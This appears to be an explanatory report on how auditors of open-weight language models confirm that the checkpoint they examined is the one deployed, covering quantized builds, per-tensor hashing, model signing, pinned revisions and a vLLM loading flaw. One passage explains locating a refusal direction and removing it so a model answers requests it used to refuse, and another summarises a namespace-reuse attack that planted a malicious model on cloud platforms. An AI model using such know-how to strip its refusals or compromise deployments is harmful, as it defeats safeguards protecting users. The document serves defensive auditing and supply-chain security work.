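# Establishing that the audited open-model checkpoint matches the deployed artefact

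## What does an audit of an open model examine, and what do people run?

An open language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are two of the largest families. Outsiders can audit the computation inside an open model as well as its answers, while customers of a closed service can examine only the answers. An audit examines a particular set of files, usually the 16-bit weights on the developer's own page, but users often run different ones. Someone may have compressed the weights to fit a laptop, blended them with another model's, or replaced the small program that formats conversations. The audit's findings apply to the deployed model only to the extent that somebody can connect the two sets of files, and that connection is often weaker than their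 shared name suggests.

### From the publisher's repository to the user's machine

Most open models are on the Hub, the model-sharing site of the company Hugging Face, where each has its own repository, a folder of files with a version history. The weight files take up nearly all the space. They usually use the safetensors format, which avoids the risk that older weight files could run code when loaded, as *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains. A configuration file gives the number of layers, their width and whatever else a program needs to rebuild the network. The tokenizer files define how to cut text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and which number stands for each token. A chat template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads. The repository normally also has a model card, a page with the developer's description and test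 scores. An unusual architecture may come with Python code that the loading program has to run.

A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, with the configuration needed to load it. A build is the complete package that somebody runs, including the tokenizer, the template and any add-ons.

Developers typically publish full-precision weights, and community members make the smaller files that people install (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). For most open models, full precision means 16 bits per weight. The smaller files are usually in the GGUF format, which packs the weights, tokenizer data, architecture settings and chat template into one file. The format comes from llama.cpp, a program that Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. The program's first README gave the main goal as running a model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook" (quoted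 in Willison, 2026). It now runs on anything from consumer machines to enterprise servers, according to Bevenius (2026) in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*.

Many users type a model's name into a local program such as Ollama and get whatever file its library holds under that name. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), the default command for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B fetches a compressed Q4_K_M file. The scores on the model card normally describe the 16-bit original. Other people use a hosting service, which runs the model on its own servers and sends back only the output. Hugging Face's menus include both options, with filters for local programs and a separate entry for hosted "Inference Providers".

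### Quantization, adapters and merges

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at 16 bits each and about 5 GB as Q4_K_M. Q4_K_M is one of several GGUF recipes, like Q5_K_M and Q8_0, and the digit in each name is the approximate number of bits per weight. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), a reference design for offline voice assistants, recommends Q4_K_M as the default for community use because it offers the best trade-off between size and quality on an ordinary processor. Outside GGUF, INT8 and INT4 mean 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and GPTQ and AWQ are methods that use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding.

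An adapter is a small set of trained weights that someone adds to a base model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights to train instead of 16.8 million. The user can load the adapter alongside the base model, or add *BA* to *W* and save the sum as an ordinary checkpoint.

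A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one model. In the simplest case, it is a weighted average of two models that share an architecture, *W* = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂. It needs no further training, and the merged weights generally differ from those of each original model.

### What is in circulation

In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, and reported that GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized distributions there. That is about ten files per repository, which fits the custom of offering each model in several sizes. *PRISM* (2026) studies how quantization and other changes shift a model's output, and the GGUF repositories it lists for its experiments generally offer six quantization recipes each, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K. By October, *Saying, Not Knowing* reported over 200,000 GGUF "builds", which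 makes sense only as a count of repositories.

The Hub had 2.67 million public model repositories when Wu and colleagues crawled it in February 2026, and over 3 million by 1 December, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn figures. So roughly one repository in fifteen holds GGUF files. Any total for all quantized models is approximate, because the Hub has no single flag for quantization. Wu and colleagues had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit", which would miss a quantized model with an uninformative name.

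*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees of models from the parent that each uploader declares. These declarations are not always reliable. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantizations and 5 were fine-tunes, copies that someone had trained further. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

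Download shares give some idea of demand. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs up to August 2025, which cover image and video generators as well as language models. Among models less than a year old, three accounts that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads. lmstudio-community alone received 16.4%, more than any original developer; DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues also put quantized models at 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before, models trained with adapters and similar methods at 8.8%, and merges at 1.3%. These three shares come from a sample of 2,875 heavily downloaded models that account for about half of all downloads, so they probably miss much of what small converters publish.

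The intermediaries are still active. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) credited them with steering "a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, is the third-largest source of derivative models, according to the platform's summer report as quoted by Constellation Research. Developers sometimes do the conversion themselves. Official GGUF files for Tencent's Hy3 appeared within eleven days of the model's July 2026 release, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026).

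Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because they can understate or overstate it. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that the public figures count any request to the server holding a model's files as a download. A company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download, while automated tests and bots fetch the same files repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose routine tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce the distortion, they counted one download per user per day and, for many comparisons, ignored models more than a year old.

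Small models also inflate the totals. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the same summer report, attributes 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known to models under a billion parameters. The Hub's counters also miss other channels, such as the Chinese site ModelScope or Ollama's own library, where a single Llama-3.2 entry reports over 81 million pulls. These numbers don't show what fraction of conversations run on quantized weights, but they do show that third-party quantized files are common enough that an auditor cannot assume the 16-bit original is in use.

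### What a finding about internals is

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a model with 8 billion weights, the list *x* that passes from layer to layer often has 4,096 entries. A finding about a model's internals links a pattern in the activations to something a person can name.

The smallest such pattern is a neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number. An auditor might find a neuron that is strongly active on French text and close to zero on everything else. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to approximate *x* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary: *x* ≈ Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where most *fᵢ* are zero. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. A feature might be active on descriptions of software vulnerabilities in any language.

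A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It typically computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the activation and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output might estimate whether the statement in the prompt is true. An auditor can find a refusal direction without training a classifier. The auditor runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averages each group's activations at one layer and token position, and takes the difference, *r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless). The auditor can then remove the part of every activation that lies along *r*. If the model now answers requests that it used to refuse, *r* helps produce the refusals.

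Each of these findings consists of numbers measured on one set of weights. "Layer 14, neuron 2,031" refers to a neuron in a particular checkpoint, and *r* is a vector in that checkpoint's activation space. Different weights produce different activations, so experiments are needed to determine whether the finding still holds.

Suppose an auditor downloads a 16-bit instruct model, which its developer trained to follow instructions in conversation. The auditor finds a refusal direction, shows that removing it stops the refusals, and publishes the result. A user runs a Q4_K_M GGUF of the same model, made by a third party. The auditor would like to know whether the published result also holds for the user's model. Pairs like this are easy to find. *PRISM* used GGUF files of seven models, and six of the sets came from third parties, including the account bartowski's conversion of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.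 Only the Qwen3-8B files came from the model's own publisher.

### Five degrees of match

That depends on what the auditor can establish about the relation between the two builds. It is useful to distinguish five degrees.

1. Same bytes. Every file in the deployed build is identical to its audited counterpart, which the auditor can confirm by comparing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). The auditor can claim that the finding describes the deployed files as they stand. It remains to show that the user's program loaded those files and computes with them in the same way.

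2. Same weight values. The files differ, but every weight has the same value in both. This happens when someone splits the weights into more files, or repacks them from safetensors into a GGUF without changing the number format. A move from bf16, the usual 16-bit format, to its older relative fp16 does not always qualify, because fp16 covers a narrower range and some extreme values change. The auditor can carry over every claim about the weights themselves, but has to check the tokenizer, template and configuration separately.

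3. A known transformation of the audited weights. The values differ, and the auditor can name the starting checkpoint, the operation and its settings: this version of the model, quantized to Q4_K_M by that version of llama.cpp, say, or that adapter added at full strength. The best evidence is to repeat the operation and obtain the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a tool, ggufpacker, that checks whether different machines can re-derive a GGUF bit for bit. The auditor can claim that the deployed weights came from the audited ones by this step and no other. Whether the finding survived the step needs a test on the build, or at least good experiments on the same kind of step.

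4. Shared ancestry only. The evidence shows that both models descend from one source, but not what happened along the way. Two fine-tunes of the same base are in this position, and so is a merge whose maker never published the recipe. The auditor has a reason to look for the same refusal direction in the deployed model, and a sensible place to start looking, but no grounds for saying that it is there.

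5. No established link. The auditor has a name or a description and nothing to back it. The audit then describes the published checkpoint and supports no claim about the deployed model.

These degrees measure the strength of the auditor's evidence, so a build can move up when better records appear, even if its files stay the same. The user's Q4_K_M file starts at the bottom because the file name and repository page are only the uploader's claims. Comparing its weights with the original may establish shared ancestry, and re-deriving the file would establish a known transformation. The file can't move higher than that because rounding has changed the weights.

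The degrees also do not measure how similarly two models behave. A model quantized to 2 bits with full documentation may behave less like the original than one with a very light but undocumented fine-tune. The documentation gives the auditor a definite operation to repeat and test.

### Models published in low precision

For some recent models, the compressed file is the original and any 16-bit checkpoint is a copy converted from it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a format of about 4.25 bits per weight. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The experts hold over 90% of the weights, and OpenAI converted them to MXFP4 during the later stages of training. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with its experts in INT4, after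 training that took the rounding into account. DeepSeek published its V3 model in an 8-bit format and supplied a script for converting it to 16 bits.

These releases are widely downloaded. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size class, and they place gpt-oss-120b among the exceptional cases, at roughly 17 to 20 times its target. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* lists an extreme case of compression, a 1-bit model with 27 billion parameters that takes up 3.9 GB, where 16-bit weights would need 54 GB.

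Much of the software for studying a model's internals is written for 16-bit or 32-bit weights, so an auditor of a model released with 4-bit weights may well convert it to higher precision first and audit the converted copy. Whether the conversion changes any values depends on the 4-bit format. An MXFP4 weight is a 4-bit number times a power of two shared by a block of 32 weights. Leaving aside extreme scales, bf16 can represent that product exactly, so an unpacked gpt-oss can have the same weight values as the release. An INT4 weight is an integer times a scale factor that need not be a power of two. The product can require more than the eight significant bits that bf16 keeps, in which case the bf16 copy differs slightly from the release. The auditor has then examined a known transformation of the published model and needs to record how the conversion was done.

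A third party may also quantize the unpacked copy again with a GGUF recipe. The auditor's file and the user's file are then both conversions of the release, and the auditor has to trace each back to it.

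## How can an auditor show that the same files were loaded?

Identical bytes are the strongest of the five degrees of match and the easiest to check. An auditor can check for them by comparing file hashes. The usual hash function for model files is SHA-256, which returns 256 bits for a file of any length. Most programs print these as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit anywhere in a 16 GB file changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash.

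If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, then for practical purposes they contain the same bytes. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has ever found such a pair. Among *n* unrelated files, the probability that any two share a hash is about *n*²/2²⁵⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for a trillion files. Forging a second file with the same hash as an audited one would take more than 2²⁰⁰ attempts by any known method.

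A matching hash doesn't show that the running program opened the file, and the comparison is only as reliable as the reference hash. Checking a file against the hash on its download page shows only that it arrived intact, because anyone able to replace the file there could probably have replaced the hash too. The auditor therefore needs a reference hash computed during the audit from the files examined.

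### Why a mismatch proves less than a match

If two hashes differ, the files differ, but perhaps not in the weights, because a safetensors file also contains a header. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which comes next and is written in JSON, a plain-text data format. The header has an entry for each tensor (a block of numbers such as a weight matrix), giving its name, number format and shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is the weights. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in bf16 comes first, its entry has the format BF16, the shape [4096, 4096] and the positions 0 and 33,554,432, because each weight takes 2 bytes.

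A file's SHA-256 hash covers the header as well as the weights, so it can change even when the weights don't. Two programs can write the same header entries in a different order or pad the header with a different number of spaces. Adding a licence note to the header's optional free-text field also changes the hash. The same is true of GGUF files. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives the example of editing one line of metadata in a GGUF file of over 8 GB. Under the site's older storage system, the user had to upload the whole file again, and the site kept full copies of both versions.

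Resharding, which means dividing the same tensors among a different number of files, changes all the file hashes. Large models have to be split into several files. In April 2025 Hugging Face recommended files of around 20 GB and accepted no file over 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits takes 140 GB, so it needed at least three files under that limit. If a company reshards the model to suit its own storage, none of its file hashes will match the originals, even though the weights are the same.

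### Hashing each tensor separately

An auditor can get around these differences by hashing the tensors one at a time. A short script reads *N*, parses the header, and finds each tensor's data between positions 8 + *N* + *begin* and 8 + *N* + *end* in the file. For each tensor *t* it computes

*h*(*t*) = SHA-256(name, number format, shape, data).

The script then sorts the results by name and compares the two lists. It can hash the sorted list to get one value for the whole model. Header order, padding, free text and how the model is split into files do not affect the result.

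The hash has to include each tensor's number format and shape because the same bytes can represent different tensors. The same two bytes usually give different numbers when read as bf16 and as fp16, and sixteen weights could form a 4 by 4 matrix or a 2 by 8 one. Where the formats agree, comparing raw bits is safer than comparing numerical values. Safetensors files may contain NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), which most programming languages treat as unequal to itself, so a numerical comparison would make two identical tensors containing NaN appear to differ.

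The script should also reject malformed files. The safetensors specification forbids two header entries with the same name, but Hugging Face warns that some parsers may not enforce this. If a file contained a duplicate, two programs might load different tensors from the same bytes. The specification also forbids gaps in the data, so in a valid file the tensor hashes together cover every byte after the header.

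The auditor can start with a quicker test. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that a program can fetch just the header over the internet and read the names, formats and shapes without downloading any weights. If these differ, the auditor knows within seconds that the files need a closer look. If they match, the auditor has learned very little about the weights, because a fine-tuned model normally has the same header entries as its parent.

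Comparing safetensors with an unquantized GGUF takes more work. A Llama checkpoint's `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in the GGUF. For Llama models, llama.cpp's converter also reorders the rows of the query and key matrices in each attention layer. It normally stores some small tensors at 32 bits. The auditor has to map the names, undo the reordering and expand both sides to 32 bits before comparing them. The expansion doesn't change any values because every bf16 or fp16 number has an exact 32-bit equivalent.

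### When a change of 16-bit format changes the weights

Converting between the two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16, is riskier. Both use one bit for the sign. bf16 uses eight bits for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven for the binary digits after the leading 1. fp16 uses five and ten, so it has finer steps over a much narrower range.

The largest finite fp16 number is 65,504. Near that size, bf16 numbers are 256 apart. The last one below the limit, 65,280, converts to fp16 exactly, but the next, 65,536, becomes infinity under the normal rounding rule. The smallest positive fp16 number is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, and any positive number below half of that, such as a weight of 0.00000001, rounds to zero.

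Converting weights from bf16 to fp16 can change small values even when it doesn't round them to zero. A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits, the last worth 2⁻⁷ times the first, and fp16 can't represent anything finer than 2⁻²⁴. Every bf16 number with a magnitude between 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.0000076) and 65,280 therefore converts exactly, but many smaller ones must be rounded.

A model can have millions of weights this small. If a model's 8 billion weights followed a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, a plausible spread for a language model, about 2.4 million would be smaller than 2⁻¹⁷ in magnitude. About two thirds of those, or one in 5,000 of all the weights, would change in the conversion, none by more than 0.00000003. Changes of that size are very unlikely to affect an audit finding, but they are enough to make most large tensors fail a strict comparison.

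If the deployed weights were converted from bf16 to fp16, the auditor can establish the link by repeating the conversion. If rounding the audited bf16 weights by the same rule gives exactly the deployed tensors, the deployed build is a known transformation of the audited one. Converting from fp16 to bf16 can also lose digits. For example, the fp16 number 1.0009765625 becomes 1 in bf16. Some serving programs convert weights in memory as they load them, so the file on disk can match the audited file even though the weights in use differ.

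### From hashes to a signed manifest

A build has many files besides the weights, so the auditor should keep a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. Comparing the manifest with the deployed build has to reveal extra files too. For example, if the model's folder contains an adapter configuration file and the PEFT library is installed, Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, loads the adapter along with the base model.

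Anyone who can edit the files can edit an unprotected manifest to match. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value but cannot produce one for a different manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works with any type of model file.

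To sign a model, the software first creates a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model's folder, except Git's own bookkeeping files. One signature covers the whole manifest, so an attacker can't combine the weights from one signed release with the configuration from another. Red Hat identifies this kind of mixing as a weakness of signing each file separately.

The software then signs the manifest and creates one small file, `model.sig` by default, containing the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them. It doesn't change the model's own files. OMS accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, but a key alone doesn't identify its owner. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties the signature to an account. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a public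 key to that identity. An automated job can sign under its own identity, such as a particular workflow on GitHub. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, so the signer has no long-lived key to protect.

Sigstore also records the event in a public log and cannot remove entries from it undetected. The signature file includes proof that the entry is in the log. An employee who signs an unauthorised model in the company's name therefore leaves a public trace. This helps only if someone at the company is watching the log, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signing tool's documentation, tells signers to do.

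To verify a model, the user gives the tool the folder, the signature file, and the signer's expected identity and login provider. The tool checks the signature, certificate and log entry, hashes the files again, and compares the new manifest with the signed one. It needs the expected identity because a valid signature from an unknown account shows only that somebody signed the files. In Red Hat's demonstration with IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct, verification succeeds on the signed folder but fails with a "Signature mismatch" error after the user deletes `config.json`, even though the weights are unchanged.

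Sigstore's tool hashes whole files or file shards. Its documentation mentions tensors as another possible unit but doesn't list them as supported. A copy with identical weights split differently across files therefore fails verification, and the auditor has to use a separate list of tensor hashes instead.

### What a signature establishes, and who signs

A successful signature check establishes that a particular identity signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that has a hidden backdoor. It also doesn't show that the developer's training run produced the files. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, point out that model hubs don't show whether an upload matches the training output. They recommend signing during training and checking the signature at every later step, which gives some evidence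 that the files came from the training run if the training system is trustworthy.

A signature on a folder does not show that a server is using that folder. Sharif notes in a draft proposal for an internet standard that Sigstore signs files at rest and does not cover a model's outputs, and that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version. A user who sees only a hosted model's answers therefore learns little from the signature on the published files.

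Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do this. Users check the signatures against NVIDIA's certificate, which they download from its site. The company's example of a signed model is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature covers the copy that NVIDIA distributes, so an auditor who examined Meta's files on Hugging Face still has to compare those files with NVIDIA's copy.

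When the signing tool came out in April 2025, Red Hat described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. An auditor working with a Hugging Face repository has to check whether it contains a signature file. If it doesn't, a good fallback is for the auditor to sign a manifest of the files examined and publish it with the findings. OMS allows this because it doesn't restrict signing to developers. Anyone who deploys the model can then check their copy against the manifest.

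### Branches, tags and commits

An audit report is more likely to name a repository than to include a manifest. Each Hugging Face repository uses Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Every saved state of the repository is a commit, identified by a string of 40 hexadecimal digits that Git computes from the contents and history. A branch, such as the default `main`, is a name that points to a commit and moves forward as the owner makes changes. A tag, such as `v1.0`, also points to a commit. Owners usually leave tags in place, but they can move them.

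Hugging Face's software fetches the latest version on `main` unless the user names another branch, a tag, a proposed change or a commit. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* specifies that users must give the full commit hash, because the seven-character abbreviation common among Git users doesn't work. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, has a rule, *B615*, that accepts only a commit as safe. It flags requests that name a tag such as `v1.0.0`, as well as requests that name no revision.

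Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes how the library tracks its downloads. The `refs` folder has a text file for each branch or tag the user has requested, containing the commit that the name pointed to at the last download. The `snapshots` folder has a subfolder for each commit, and the files in it are links to the actual contents, which are stored in a third folder, `blobs`. To find a cached file for `main`, a program reads the commit from `refs/main` and goes to the matching snapshot. Two offline machines with the same settings can therefore run different weights, because each uses the version of `main` that was current when it last connected. An auditor can read the exact commit from the snapshot's folder name.

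A single load can mix files from different versions of a model. According to the answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, Transformers works out the commit early in the load and uses it to search the local cache. If a file isn't there, the library downloads it using the name the user requested, such as `main`. If the owner updates `main` during the load, the user could end up with an old configuration and new weights. `snapshot_download`, which downloads a whole repository, resolves the name once and takes every file from that commit. Requesting the full commit avoids the problem with either method.

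### Which hash does Hugging Face show?

Git handles multi-gigabyte files poorly, so Hugging Face stores large files such as model weights elsewhere and puts a short pointer file in the repository for each one. The pointer contains the large file's size and SHA-256 hash. The commit identifier depends on the pointer's contents, so a full commit identifier fixes the weights as well as the small files.

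Since acquiring XetHub in August 2024, Hugging Face has been moving large files to a storage system called Xet. Xet cuts a file into chunks of about 64 KiB (minimum 8, maximum 128) and stores each distinct chunk once, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains. The file's contents determine where the cuts fall, so if someone inserts a few bytes near the start, the later cuts still fall at the same places in the data and most chunks stay the same. Someone who edits a line of metadata in an 8 GB GGUF file now uploads a little new data instead of the whole file.

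Xet identifies a file by a hash of its chunks' hashes. It computes the chunk hashes with a method based on BLAKE3, not SHA-256, according to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*. The Xet hash looks much like a SHA-256 value but will never match the SHA-256 of the same file, so an auditor who compares the two will see a mismatch even when the files are identical. The hash to record is the SHA-256 of the whole file. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* confirms that the pointer file still contains it and has a separate field for the Xet hash.

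In the local cache, the name of a large file in `blobs` is its SHA-256, while the name of a small one is the SHA-1 that Git computed for it. Git adds a short prefix before hashing, so an ordinary SHA-1 program gives a different value. Researchers have also constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The auditor should therefore compute a fresh SHA-256 for the configuration, tokenizer and template files.

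The names in `blobs` don't prove that the contents are unchanged, because a program can edit a cached file without changing its name. In October 2025 Hugging Face's developers were reviewing a command, `hf cache verify`, that recomputes the checksums. It lists the files in the online revision, finds any that are missing on either side, and compares the rest (Hugging Face, 2025). It can check an ordinary folder as well as the cache. Because it checks the local copy against what the Hub holds now, the original repository must still be there.

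### Names that move to other files or other owners

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then create a model with the old model's name, and software that requests the model by name will download the replacement.

A transfer gives users no warning, whereas a simple deletion causes an error until someone takes the name. If an organisation moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, and users' software keeps working. If the organisation then deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, the redirect stops, and users who may never have known they depended on it get the stranger's files.

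Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that offers models from Hugging Face. Its verified list included models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own computer. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment in which it ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be re-registered. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models and blocking their deployment.

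Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit and keeping copies of important models in storage that the organisation controls. If a stranger's repository has replaced the original, it won't contain that commit, so the request should fail. The copy helps auditors if the audited repository disappears. A saved manifest can still identify a deployed copy of the same files, but nobody can repeat a conversion or test a finding without the original weights.

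Ollama's model names don't identify a fixed file either. A request without a tag defaults to `latest`, and a tag such as `8b` can be moved to a different file. According to a tutorial by the hosting company centron, publishers sometimes reissue a tag after fixing a problem with the quantization, so an update can replace the weights under the same name. In *Site problem for ollama pull*, a user on Hugging Face's forum reported asking Ollama for the Q8_0 file from a repository whose name ended in "V6-GGUF" and finding that the manifest pointed to a 36.9 GB file with "V5" in its name. A reply suggested that this was probably intended. This is one user's report, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't infer the file from the repository's name.

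An auditor can identify the files from Ollama's manifest, which Ollama's documentation describes as a list of components, including the configuration, template and weights, each with its SHA-256. If Ollama downloaded a GGUF, the hash of the weights component is that of the GGUF file, so the auditor can compare it with the SHA-256 on Hugging Face. The template may be a separate component, in which case the GGUF's hash does not cover it.

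### CVE-2026-47155: a pinned model with unpinned parts

An operator pins a model by requesting a full commit. Until mid-2026, for some models, the serving program vLLM did not load every file from that commit. The flaw affects all versions before 0.22.0 and is listed as CVE-2026-47155 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) dates the advisory to 10 June, and the catalogue entry followed on 22 June.

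vLLM lets the operator set one revision for the model and another for any Python code that comes with it. The advisory, which is available in full as Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, lists several places where vLLM failed to pass these settings on:

- When a model needed Python code from a repository, vLLM dropped the code revision, and the code could come from the default version.
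- When the operator named a GGUF file directly, in the form `repo/file.gguf`, vLLM downloaded it without the model revision.
- For Kimi-K2.5, a model that accepts images, vLLM loaded the image processor, which prepares pictures for the model, without the revision.
- For BGE-M3, a model for searching documents, vLLM loaded two sets of secondary weights from the default version.
- For Kimi-Audio, it did the same with the configuration and weights of the part that processes sound.

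Kimi-Audio is the advisory's strongest example. Moonshot AI's repository for Kimi-Audio-7B-Instruct contains the main language model and, in a subfolder, a copy of Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Kimi-Audio uses Whisper to turn sound into activations that the language model can process. vLLM loaded the main weights from the pinned commit. But vLLM's code for Kimi-Audio declared the Whisper weights as a second source without specifying a revision, and the general loading routine did not add the pinned one. As a result, vLLM loaded the Whisper files from the current `main`.

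Suppose an auditor examines commit A and the operator pins it. Moonshot later updates the Whisper subfolder in commit B. The next time the server downloads the model, it combines the language model from A with the Whisper weights from B. The operator's settings, and any audit record based on them, will still refer to A. If the combination causes problems and the operator reverts to an earlier pinned commit, the Whisper files won't revert with it. A probe the auditor trained on the language model's response to speech would now receive activations from a different audio component.

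The direct GGUF path affects more people who run quantized models. An operator could choose a reviewed commit of a GGUF repository, name the file, and instead receive whatever file had that name on the default branch. The only evidence of the substitution would be in the downloaded files.

MITRE's *Artifact Pin Decay in vLLM allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* (2026), the official catalogue entry, gives the flaw a severity of 6.5 out of 10. It rates the possible effect on integrity as high, and also the difficulty of an attack, since an attacker would need some way to change the unpinned files. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 23 June. The advisory reports no actual compromise and no bypass of vLLM's setting against running a repository's code. Its evidence of how the loader behaved is still enough to cast doubt on audit records from affected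 deployments, because an ordinary update by an honest developer would have affected those records in the same way as an attack.

vLLM 0.22.0 fixes the listed cases. Operators on older versions can download the whole repository at one commit, check it against a manifest, and give vLLM the local folder instead of the repository's name, so the loader has no branch to read from.

### Recording the files that were opened

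The vLLM case shows that the requested revision is evidence of what the operator intended to load. To establish what the server loaded, the auditor has to start from the files that the process opened. On Linux, the tool `strace` can log every file a program opens from the moment it starts. Listing the open files later, with a tool such as `lsof`, is easier but can miss weight files, because many programs close them after copying them to the graphics processor.

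The auditor then follows each path through any links to the actual file and hashes it. Someone could replace a file between the load and the hash, so it is best to put the build on storage the server can read but not change and to hash it there before starting the server. The record should contain at least the following.

| Entry | What to write down | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Repository or registry name, requested revision, and the commit or manifest hash it resolved to | A branch, tag or owner that changed |
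| Files | Path, size and SHA-256 of every model file opened, including code and secondary weights | A component from another revision, as with Kimi-Audio |
| Tensors | Name, number format, shape and hash of each tensor | Identical weights in rearranged files |
| Loaded format | Number format of the weights in memory | Conversion from bf16 to fp16 during loading |
| Additions | Adapters and their strength, and any template or setting supplied at launch | Changes that the base model's folder does not contain |
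| Software | Name and exact version of the serving program | A version with a known loading flaw |
| Time | When the process started | A restart since the last check |

If every opened file has the same SHA-256 as its audited counterpart and no files have been added, the auditor can claim the first degree of match for the files. If the file hashes differ but the tensor hashes agree, the weights have the second degree of match. A quantized or merged build will fail both comparisons even if its maker was honest, so the auditor needs to trace its origin another way.

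The record describes one run of the server. A restart can download different files if the branch has moved, or pick up an edited file, so the operator should save a new record after each restart and compare it with the last.

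## Do the tokenizer and chat template match?

The chat template and tokenizer convert a conversation into the list of whole numbers that a language model takes as input. Both can change while the weights stay the same, and identical weights give identical results only if they receive identical input. An auditor who has matched the weights therefore still has to check that the template and tokenizer match.

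The chat template runs before the tokenizer and puts markers around each message to show who sent it. It may also add default instructions, tool descriptions or the date. It normally ends by opening the model's turn, so that the model continues with an answer. Fogel and colleagues explain that most templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language for filling in text with conditions and loops.

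Unsloth's *Gemma 4*, a guide to running Google's family of open models, writes out the full prompt for the question "What is the capital of France?" The prompt begins with a start token, followed by a system turn that contains only the token for switching on thinking, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The user's turn comes next, followed by a marker that opens a new turn, the word "model" and a line break. The whole prompt is roughly 22 tokens long, and the question accounts for seven of them.

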